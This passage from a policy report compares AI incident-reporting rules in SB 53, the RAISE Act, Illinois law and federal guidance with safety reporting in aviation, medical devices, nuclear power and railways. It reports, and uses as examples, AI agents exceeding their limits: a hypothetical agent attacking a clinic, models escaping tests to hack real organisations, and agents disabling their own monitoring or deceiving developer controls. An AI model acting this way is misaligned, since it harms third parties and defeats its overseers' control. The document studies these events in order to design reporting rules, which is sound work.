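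Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended incident reporting for AI. They noted that government monitoring in other fields brings in reports of "near misses, and other unforeseen hazards" as well as injuries. Wiener's new bill drew on their work. According to the committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and written for a July hearing, the draft then had four incident clauses, two of which required no harm. Those two covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any deception aimed at the developer's controls outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Neither required evidence of increased risk. The loss-of-control clause required harm, but property damage was enough.

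In July Wiener also agreed to add a fifth clause, which would have required a developer to report the first instance of "attaining a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold." Each developer would have set these thresholds in its own published safety protocol, and large developers already used them. The July analysis quotes Google's statement in its Gemini 2.5 Pro documentation that the model had passed an early warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. It also quotes OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

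This was the only trigger in these bills that a capability alone could have met. If the hypothetical agent's maker had retested it after the memory upgrade and found that it had crossed the company's own hacking threshold, a report would have been due before the attack in March. But a company could have set its thresholds high, and the clause, like any capability trigger, depended on testing.

The clause did not survive. By the version of 5 September 2025, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", as the September analysis puts it, partly by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Comparing the texts shows what this involved:

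- Theft of weights now required death or bodily injury.
- Damage to property no longer counted for loss of control.
- Deception had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.
- The clause on capability thresholds was gone.

The committee does not mention the missing clause in its list of changes, but it says the amendments merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities", which the clause relied on, into the definition of catastrophic risk.

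One of the law's formal findings still reads as if the clause were there. According to this finding, timely incident reports enable the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Under the enacted definition, an incident report can alert the government to such a capability only after it has contributed to harm or to a sufficiently alarming deception. SB 53 also requires separate reports on new models and on risks from internal use, whether or not an incident has occurred.

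### The arguments for and against narrowing

Opponents of the July draft mostly objected to uncertainty. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that companies could face investigation over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" and allow more time to investigate. They also said a developer could not realistically report incidents involving systems that other companies had built on its model and that it did not control. This objection is serious for models whose weights anyone can download.

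Supporters wanted authorities to learn of problems early. The committee said the aim was to identify and reduce potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gave a similar reason. The enacted law can still serve this purpose to some extent. A single bodily injury is enough to require a report under the clauses on weights and loss of control, so authorities could learn of a problem after one person has been hurt and before 50 have. But this works only if the harm builds up gradually and somebody recognises that the model caused the first injury.

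The July clause on weights was too broad. An employee who opened a weights file without permission, out of curiosity, would have created a reportable incident. But the objections that the committee reprinted do not single out weight theft, and legislators could have narrowed the clause without requiring an injury, by applying the test of increased risk that they added to the deception clause. The clause would then have required a report if a foreign intelligence service copied a model with dangerous biological knowledge, but not for the curious employee. The test is vague, but legislators evidently thought it workable for deception.

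Trade groups also complained that a fine of up to $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. As enacted, SB 53 applies that penalty only to "large" frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they fail to do so.

### New York's change of definition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its definition of a "safety incident" was very close to SB 1047's. It covered any known case of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also covered four kinds of event if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm: autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, theft or escape of model weights, critical failure of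 controls, and unauthorised use.

Under that version, the maker of the hypothetical agent would at least have had to consider a report in March. The agent had attacked a clinic without being asked to, which is autonomous behaviour of the kind described, so the maker would have had to decide whether the attack was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. There is a good argument that it was, since the same skill would work against many other servers, though a company could reasonably argue that one failed attack on one clinic proves little. The theft of a powerful model's weights would have been more clearly reportable. An ability found in a laboratory test would still not have been reportable unless an event of the listed kinds had also occurred.

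Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law much closer to California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to replace the bill's whole text with SB 53 or else veto it. In a compromise, Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and legislators agreed to amend it. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one containing California's four clauses, word for word. It became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*, and the new article takes effect on 1 January 2027.

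| Event | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | RAISE Act, 2025 version | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted and RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or unauthorised access to them | Harm not required, but increased risk is | Harm not required, but increased risk is | Harm not required | Harm required (death or bodily injury) |
| Catastrophic or critical harm | No separate clause | Harm required | Harm required | Harm required |
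| Model acts autonomously or escapes control | Harm not required, but increased risk is | Harm not required, but increased risk is | Harm required (injury or property damage) | Harm required (death or bodily injury) |
| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls | No separate clause | No separate clause | Harm not required | Harm not required, but increased risk is |
| Model first reaches a dangerous-capability threshold | Not covered | Not covered | Harm not required (amendment agreed in July) | Not covered |

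New York legislators kept a reporting deadline that starts running earlier than California's. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. California's law and Hochul's proposal allowed 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

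"Reasonable belief" concerns how sure the developer must be, not which incidents must be reported. Suppose a hospital tells the agent's developer that a patient has fallen ill, probably because the agent altered a prescription. In New York the 72 hours may start with that call, while in California the developer could argue that it has not yet discovered an incident. If the hospital instead reports that a nurse noticed the altered prescription in time, neither state requires a report under the injury clauses. As with the "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link in the EU's Article 73, a developer may act on incomplete evidence of a harm, but the harm must have occurred.

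The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists other additions to the California model, including a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services that is funded by fees on developers and can issue rules. That office might explain what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means, which would make the deception clause easier to apply. It probably could not remove the words "death or bodily injury" by rule, because they are in the statute.

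### Illinois

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. The bill defines catastrophic risk with California's figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized". Illinois therefore likely also requires an injury before weight theft or loss of control must be reported, but not for deception. This is an inference from the laws' shared design, not a quotation of the bill's incident clauses.

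Illinois's reporting procedure is closer to New York's. Developers must report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the risk is imminent, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that its independent audit requirement starts a year later. From 2029, the emergency agency must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed and recommend updates to the law, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

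All three laws allow a role for federal rules. In California and New York, the state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, and if it does, failing to meet that standard violates state law. Federal guidance that covered near misses could become part of state law this way if a state designated it. But developers would choose whether to follow it, and few are likely to accept a wider duty unless they already have to meet it elsewhere.

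## How do aviation, medical-device and nuclear rules capture danger before anyone is hurt?

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's pilots had made the same mistake there about six weeks earlier and survived, but their warning never reached TWA. The crash led the US government to set up a voluntary system for reporting aviation dangers, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Aviation, medical-device and nuclear rules also make some reports compulsory before anyone is injured, but each field words the conditions for reporting differently.

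### A warning that stayed inside one airline

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) traced the crash of Flight 514 to a misunderstanding between pilots and air traffic controllers. A controller cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles from the airport without mentioning a minimum altitude. The pilots took the clearance as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the runway. The captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one stretch, but decided that the clearance allowed the lower altitude. The aircraft hit a slope at about 1,670 feet. Earlier that morning, another pilot cleared for the same approach had asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely.

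The crew who landed safely in October flew for United Airlines, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). They had also descended to 1,800 feet too early, and they noticed the mistake only when they reviewed the chart after landing. They reported it to an internal programme that United had started that January, which accepted anonymous reports and promised not to punish anyone for them.

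United followed up on the report with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) control tower at Dulles, and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance closer to the airport and monitor flights by radar when they had time. It also showed the chart to several of its other pilots, who all read it correctly. United concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA, and it sent a reminder to its own crews. The FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe flight procedures around airports, and witnesses told the investigators that people kept quiet because they feared punishment.

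The FAA already knew about the confusion, so the missing channel was only part of the problem. In December 1970 it had warned its controllers that pilots might misread this kind of clearance, but it cancelled the notice six months later. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing cause. A better reporting system might have shown the FAA that pilots were still making the mistake, but it could not have forced the agency to fix the problem.

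### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in spring 1975. Pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the FAA, because it can fine them and suspend their certificates. In August the FAA agreed that NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, which has no such power, would receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976. NASA runs it, while the FAA pays for it and grants the legal protection.

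The current rules are in the Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators or "any other person" may report "actual or potential discrepancies and deficiencies in aviation safety". This wording covers hazards as well as near misses, since a potential deficiency need not have caused any event. It is very vague, but that is acceptable in a voluntary system because nobody faces a penalty for failing to report.

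A report then goes through several steps:

1. NASA staff check whether it describes a crime or an accident. If so, they forward it to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name still on it.
2. If they need more detail, they can contact the reporter, using an identification strip attached to the form.
3. They stamp the strip with the time and return it to the reporter as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy.
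4. They delete any other information that could identify the reporter or anyone named in the report.
5. If the report points to a hazard that needs attention, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can correct it, such as the FAA. Urgent information goes out promptly once the names are gone.

NASA's analysts include active pilots and retired pilots, controllers and mechanics. They cannot order changes, but they can send an alert asking an organisation to evaluate a problem and consider correcting it.

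The FAA may not use the report against anyone in an enforcement case, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their certificate. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence. The reporter must also have had no violation on record for the previous five years and must have filed within 10 days, with the returned strip as proof of the date. Controllers have a separate programme.

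A report in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's newsletter, illustrates the bargain. A private pilot flying up the California coast called controllers at least four times without an answer, then strayed into controlled airspace at Monterey for about a minute. The pilot admitted losing track of the airspace, but also described years of poor radio contact along a stretch of the coast and proposed a site for a new transceiver. An enforcement case would have dealt with the airspace violation, but the authorities also learned from the report about the radio gap, which could affect other pilots.

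### What the reports add up to

In June 2026 NASA's aviation safety reporting system received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent almost half of the reports, and controllers and mechanics together sent about 6%. Reports now generally exceed 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), compared with 2,568 in March 1996. Over 50 years the system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts.

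These numbers measure how willing people are to report, not how dangerous flying is. NASA does not verify the reports it publishes, and a popular programme will receive more of them even if flying becomes no more dangerous. NASA says the system considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. But it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. Wei and Heim still judge ASRS a success, partly because it has uncovered information that no other source had.

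Reporting a hazard does not guarantee that anyone removes it. In the same August 2026 newsletter, a controller describes a small aircraft crossing the approach to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey on a collision course with a jet. Neither aircraft was on the controller's frequency. The controller asks for a change to the airspace because nothing keeps such traffic away from part of the approach, and adds that controllers "have been screaming about this for years". As with the Dulles approach in 1974, people who worked with the hazard already knew about it.

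### Aviation's compulsory reports

The voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System supplements compulsory reporting. The international definitions of "accident" and "serious incident" come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, maintains. An accident involves a death, a serious injury, major damage to an aircraft or its disappearance. A serious incident involves "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". A note adds that the two differ "only in the result". Governments must investigate serious incidents involving all but the lightest aircraft, to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame.

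ICAO offers two ways to judge whether an accident had a "high probability" of happening. The first is a list of typical serious incidents, which includes narrowly avoiding a flight into terrain. United's October flight would probably fit that description. The second is to ask whether the incident could credibly have become an accident and how many defences were left to prevent it. If only luck prevented the accident, the incident is serious. The hypothetical agent's failed attack in March would qualify under this test.

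The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 also covers less serious events. It defines an occurrence as a safety-related event "which endangers or which, if not corrected or addressed, could endanger" an aircraft or a person. Pilots, engineers, controllers and other professionals must report occurrences that may pose a significant risk, and a separate regulation lists them by type. A near collision with terrain is on the list, so a pilot who has one does not need to estimate the probability of a crash. The individual has 72 hours to report, and the employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authority.

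The regulation also requires channels for voluntarily reporting anything else that someone perceives as an actual or potential hazard, so dangers missing from the compulsory list can still be reported. It protects reporters from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

Compulsory reporting works only if someone notices the danger. The United pilots on the October flight did not know that anything had gone wrong until they studied the chart on the ground. If they had not studied it, they would not have filed a report, however the rules defined a serious incident.

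### Medical devices: what if it happened again?

In the United States, Part 803 of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) medical-device regulations requires a manufacturer to report when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report when a device has malfunctioned and "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" if the malfunction "were to recur". It normally has 30 days from learning of either kind of event to report it, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

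Under the recurrence test, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if the first failure was not a near miss. Suppose a defibrillator fails during a routine check in a hospital storeroom. No patient was present, so it would be a stretch to call this a near miss, but the manufacturer must report it because a patient could die if the same fault recurred during a cardiac arrest. Engineers still have to judge what is "likely". Under the FDA's broad reading of the word, a malfunction is reportable if the chance of death or serious injury is more than remote.

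The history of Philips's breathing machines shows both the value and the main weakness of this trigger. Some of the company's ventilators and sleep-apnoea machines contained sound-damping foam that could crumble, and users might inhale the particles. Crumbling foam is a malfunction, and if it recurred, it could seriously harm someone whose lungs were already weak. According to the FDA, Philips had filed 30 reports that it associated with the foam before April 2021, none involving an injury or death. Under a purely harm-based rule, the agency might not have received any of them.

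Philips recalled millions of machines in June 2021. In 2023 journalists at ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* reported that the company had received more than 3,700 complaints about the foam over 11 years and had withheld most of them from the FDA. Philips has said it assessed complaints case by case. The recurrence test leaves that assessment to the manufacturer, which has a commercial reason to decide a fault is harmless. American hospitals are only a partial check, because they must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions.

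The test would require a report on the hypothetical agent in March, because the agent did not perform as intended and a second attack on a clinic could plausibly injure a patient. The test would also cover an attack that the agent's own safety filter stopped, if the filter could not be relied on to stop the next one. But it would not cover an ability to break in that the agent had not yet used, since the test applies only after a device has malfunctioned.

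### Nuclear power: a condition is enough

Nuclear rules can require a report even when nothing has malfunctioned. Under wording the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2000, a power plant's operator must notify the commission within eight hours of finding "any event or condition" that leaves the plant "in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". The operator must also submit a written report within 60 days.

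A nuclear plant's licence rests on a safety analysis, which describes the accidents the designers considered and calculates how the plant would withstand them. A condition is "unanalyzed" if the real plant differs from the one in the analysis, because those calculations may then no longer hold. The words "significantly degrades" exclude trivial differences. Related clauses cover a main safety barrier that is "seriously degraded" and any condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job, including a newly discovered design error.

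Operators of several American plants filed reports of this kind in 2013 and 2014. The wires to the control-room meters that showed the current from the plant's batteries had no fuses. Engineers realized that a fire in one area could short-circuit the wires, overheat them and start a second fire elsewhere, damaging equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely. No fire had occurred and the meters worked normally. Many of the engineers found the problem by checking their own wiring after hearing about the same fault at other plants, whereas United's 1974 warning never reached other airlines.

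This trigger can fail when damage goes unnoticed, as a more serious case shows. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity where leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining roughly three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the reactor's pressure. Nobody was hurt, and the operator had to report the cavity because a main safety barrier was seriously degraded. But the corrosion had been going on for years, and the duty to report began only when somebody found the cavity, which earlier inspections had missed.

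Each of these triggers would work differently if legislators rewrote it for AI. The last column shows when the maker of the hypothetical agent would first have something to report.

| Trigger | Operative test | Does an event have to occur first? | Earliest report on the hypothetical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (voluntary) | An actual or potential safety deficiency | No | When an employee notices the new ability and chooses to report it |
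| ICAO serious incident | A high probability of an accident | Yes | The failed attack in March |
| EU aviation occurrence | An event that could endanger someone if not corrected | Yes, for compulsory reports | The failed attack in March |
| US device malfunction | Death or serious injury is likely if the malfunction recurs | Yes | The failed attack in March |
| US nuclear condition | An unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety | No | When a test reveals the ability, if the company's safety analysis had assumed the agent lacked it |

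### Why the railway version struggled

American railways have tried to copy ASRS, with much less success. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) started the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, or C3RS, as a pilot in 2007, and NASA receives its reports too. NASA removes the names from each report. At the participating railway, a team of managers, employees and FRA staff then analyses the report and recommends corrections.

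GAO's *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022), an audit for Congress, found that only 23 of nearly 800 American railways had joined by August 2022. The railways outside the system employed about 77% of eligible workers. Those that GAO interviewed said they had similar internal systems or worried about confidentiality. GAO criticised the FRA for not sharing lessons with the wider industry. The FRA has since posted newsletters and success stories, but participation does not appear to have grown much. The Department of Transportation counted 27 railways in January 2024. The FRA's *Participating Railroads* page listed 21 in August 2026, including a historic site and a pilot at Norfolk Southern, although the two counts may treat small subsidiaries differently.

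Public pressure has not changed this either. In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and the following month all the largest freight railways promised to join the system. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* reported that two and a half years after the derailment none had fully joined, though BNSF and Norfolk Southern had run partial trials. The companies complained that the system was cumbersome and no better than their own. In March 2025 the FRA disbanded the working group negotiating their participation, having concluded that further meetings would achieve little.

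The main difference from aviation is probably that the employer has to agree. A pilot can report to NASA without asking an airline, because the penalty that ASRS waives comes from the FAA, which has already agreed to this. In the railway system, the employer disciplines drivers and revokes their certification, so they are protected only if the employer signs an agreement. If a railway declines to sign, its workers can't take part in the system.

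The Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), a rule published in April, removes some paperwork but leaves that choice with the railways. It bars a participating railway from revoking a driver's or conductor's certification over a close call that the system has accepted. A close call must be an unsafe event that "had a potential for more serious adverse consequences", so the protection requires an event but not harm. The protection excludes events that cause any injury, release hazardous material or involve a wilful violation, among others. Under the existing agreements, workers also lose protection if a manager saw the event happen.

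Even where a large railway takes part, workers may not trust the system. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) studied a trial at three sites of one large freight railway. Employees doubted that their reports would stay confidential or that they would escape discipline. Their caution was reasonable, because the trial was due to last only 12 months and the company had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year. The evidence comes from the first nine months, which may have been too early for trust to develop.

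The same evaluation found a problem similar to the one in 1974. Each site had its own review team, and one team discovered that outdated terminology was creating a safety issue and corrected it locally. When the researchers asked, its members agreed that other sites probably had the same issue, but they had not recommended a wider correction. Collecting reports in a neutral place had not ensured that other sites learned of the issue, even within a single company.

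Members of Congress introduced a bill in February 2026 that would require the largest freight railways and Amtrak, which already participates, to take part for two years, according to the trade article *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*.

### What carries over to AI

The recurrence test from medical devices is probably the easiest of these triggers to adapt. It doesn't require statistics on how often AI systems fail or arguments about how close a particular event came to disaster. It may even suit AI better than medical devices, because thousands of customers can run copies of the same model, so a fault that appears once is quite likely to appear again, and in a more dangerous setting. The main difficulty is defining "malfunction", because a general-purpose agent, unlike a pump, rarely has a specification that states everything it should refuse to do.

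The nuclear trigger is more promising for capabilities, but a condition can be "unanalysed" only if someone has written an analysis and a regulator can hold the company to it. AI law is beginning to require such documents, such as the risk assessments under the EU AI Act and the safety frameworks that large developers must write under SB 53. Legislators could require a company to report whenever it finds that a model can do something dangerous that its risk assessment had assumed it could not. However, these assessments are much less exact than a reactor's safety analysis, and a company with a vague assessment could argue that it had considered the ability all along.

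Aviation's long lists of reportable events are harder to copy. They reflect decades of accident investigations, so a pilot or mechanic can usually recognise a listed event. AI agents have existed for only a few years, and a list written today would omit failures that nobody has seen yet. A reasonable start would be a short list combined with an open channel for reporting hazards, like the one in the EU's aviation rules.

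AI engineers also differ from the people who report in aviation. Pilots and controllers are trained, licensed professionals who can recognise an unsafe approach, and the FAA can encourage them to report by promising not to suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence and, like railway workers, mainly fear their employers, so a government that wanted candid reports would need to limit what employers could do, as some proposals for AI reporters would. Wei and Heim add that unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, hardly exist in the AI industry, and that competition discourages developers from sharing technical details that others could learn from. Anonymity would also be harder to achieve. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build the most powerful models, so a useful description of a failure might identify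 the company even without a name.

An independent recipient would be easier to arrange, because it is a matter of institutional design. None of the bodies that receive reports under existing AI laws is quite as separate from enforcement as NASA, although Cal OES comes closer than most because California's Attorney General brings cases under SB 53. A government could assign a separate voluntary reporting channel to a technical agency with no power to punish. It would also have to decide who acts on the alerts. When NASA warns of a dangerous landing approach, the FAA can redesign it. For AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggests that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that reports reveal, and that governments should look for gaps where no regulator has authority. A dangerous ability in a general-purpose agent may well fall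 into such a gap, because the same agent can work in both a clinic and a bank.

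## What do the AI definitions that cover near misses say?

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance that defines AI incidents. Under its definitions, an AI developer can have an incident to report even if it affects nobody outside the company. Researchers and California's government have proposed widening the binding rules too, but those proposals are still recommendations.

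### The control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as "significant uninstructed actions" by an AI agent that compromise its operator's limits. Those limits can be any policies, controls or security measures that define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. They may be "explicit or implicit", so an agent can breach an unwritten limit.

Under this definition, the hypothetical agent's failed attack on the clinic in March is a control incident. The customer had asked it to find a missing file, and no sensible reading of that request includes attacking a stranger's server. The attack's failure would only make the incident less severe.

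"Uninstructed" excludes any action that the operator or "any adversarial source" directed. An adversarial source could be a criminal who hides a command in a document that the agent reads (prompt injection) or someone who deliberately builds a model with a hidden backdoor. The agencies would not treat the resulting actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

This exclusion separates control incidents, which the AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's network on its own initiative causes both. But the agencies also give examples of control incidents that need not involve hacking, such as an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation. During tests, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department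 website. Hoefer considers this a likely control incident because nobody had hacked the model or told it to leave the practice form.

Federal law already defines one kind of incident without requiring damage. Its definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote for comparison, covers an event that "imminently jeopardizes" a system and even an imminent threat that someone will violate a security policy.

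The word "uninstructed" could be hard to apply, because a company may know what an agent did long before it knows why. A company might learn from its logs within minutes that the agent attacked a server, but need weeks to find out whether a hidden command on one of thousands of web pages prompted the attack. Until then, it can't be sure that it has had a control incident. A binding version of the definition would need to cover unexplained actions too, or companies could wait until they knew the cause before reporting.

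It is also unclear how general an instruction can be and still count as directing the agent's actions. If the customer had told the agent to recover the file "whatever it takes", the agent's maker could argue that the customer had directed the attack. The reference to implicit policies suggests otherwise, since few customers would mean to authorise a crime, but reviewers could reasonably disagree about milder cases.

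### The control near-miss

The agencies define a "control near-miss" as an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The event only has to come close to a control incident, which itself need not harm anyone, so it can be further from causing an injury than an ordinary near miss.

Suppose the agent's safety filter had blocked the March attack before it left the company's servers. The AI Incident Database would probably not archive the blocked attack, but it could well count as a control near-miss under the federal wording, since a gap in the filter would have let it through.

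The required likelihood is low. An aviation event is a serious incident only if an accident was highly probable, but under this guidance a control incident need only have been "reasonably foreseeable." The agencies also tell developers to design security "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" (SI, for super intelligence, is the current federal term for advanced AI). If developers should expect this, a control incident is foreseeable whenever a capable agent runs in an environment with an unrepaired fault. A company that finds a network gateway left open after a test might have a near miss to report, even if the agent never went through it.

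The word "occurrence" probably rules out such a broad reading. An open gateway is a condition rather than an occurrence. The agencies describe near-misses as events that may reveal weaknesses in controls, which suggests that the weakness alone does not count. An ability that an agent has never tried to use would not count either. But almost any small event involving the open gateway, such as the agent scanning it, could turn the condition into a near-miss.

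### What developers should report, and to whom

The last three of the guidance's ten practices are for developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the agencies created channels for companies to report both control incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen controls before an agent resumes work.

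The developer decides whether an event qualifies. NIST, NSA and CISA advise each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, two laboratories could disagree about whether the same behaviour was "significant". The agencies also recommend that companies give affected outsiders a way to report events, which could reveal some that the company's own monitoring missed.

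Near misses are harder to detect and report than injuries because they may leave no victim to complain. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. The federal agencies caution against relying on such monitors alone.

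Slides from a workshop that NIST held in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. The voluntary federal channels look more like information sharing, even though the agencies file them under "Report". A loose definition is therefore easier to defend for these channels, as it is for NASA's aviation system.

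NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the remaining work, which includes updating NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Responsibilities need clarifying because, in a case like the server agent's, the customer sees the agent's activity on its own servers and the maker sees how the model behaves across all customers, so neither may have enough information to recognise a near miss.

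The White House is setting up a separate process for reporting incidents. In October, its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. According to Hoefer, the process covers more than control incidents, since it also includes breaches and jailbreaks, in which a person manipulates a model into ignoring its safeguards.

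That "must" probably has no legal force. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out of a test environment. Members of Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### Training and evaluation

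The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance focuses particularly on models that are not yet on the market and models with reduced safeguards. It has this focus because it followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations.

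California's SB 53 partly excludes test settings. Its deception clause does not apply in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, and its other clauses require harm. The federal definitions have no such exception, but the word "uninstructed" excludes some of the same cases. A tester who orders an agent to try to escape from a practice network has instructed it to do so, so an escape that stays within the exercise is not a control incident. It becomes one if the agent leaves the exercise and enters a live network.

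Under the federal wording, whether an event counts as an incident depends on what the operator permitted, while under SB 53 it depends on the purpose of the test. The federal approach seems better when an agent really escapes, because an uncontrolled agent on a live network is equally dangerous whatever the test was for.

It works less well for tests of spontaneous misbehaviour. A laboratory might give an agent an ordinary task and watch whether it switches off its own monitoring. An agent that does so has acted without instruction and compromised a measure that exists to ensure human oversight. Under a literal reading of the definition, each positive result is a control incident, so the laboratory that tests most carefully would have the most to report. This is the best argument for an exception like California's. A narrower exception could cover only tests in which the monitor is a dummy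 and no real safeguard fails. Developers might also exclude these results by treating the agent's action as not "significant", but the agencies do not define that word.

"Significant" has to exclude a great deal, because an agent working on a task for hours does many things nobody specifically told it to do. A coding agent may install a program, edit a neighbouring folder or message a colleague without being asked, and any of these could break an implicit policy. A company that reads "significant" strictly will discard early signs of dangerous behaviour, but one that reads it loosely will count routine untidiness as incidents.

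### One event under two wordings

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical agent tests it on a practice network and tells it to stay there. The agent finds a fault in the network's gateway, passes through and reaches the login page of a real clinic, where it stops. It doesn't try a password, and the clinic's staff notice nothing.

Under the guidance, this is very likely a control incident. Nobody instructed the agent to leave the test network, and it broke an explicit limit on its task. It doesn't matter that the clinic was unaffected, because the guidance covers actions that "may or may not affect an external party". The only real argument is over the word "significant", and leaving a test network is the kind of event that prompted the guidance.

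Four days after the guidance appeared, an NSA (2026) press release described control incidents differently, as "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The agent's visit to the login page had no obvious impact on anyone, so it would probably not be an incident under that description. It could still be a near miss, since the agent might easily have gone further.

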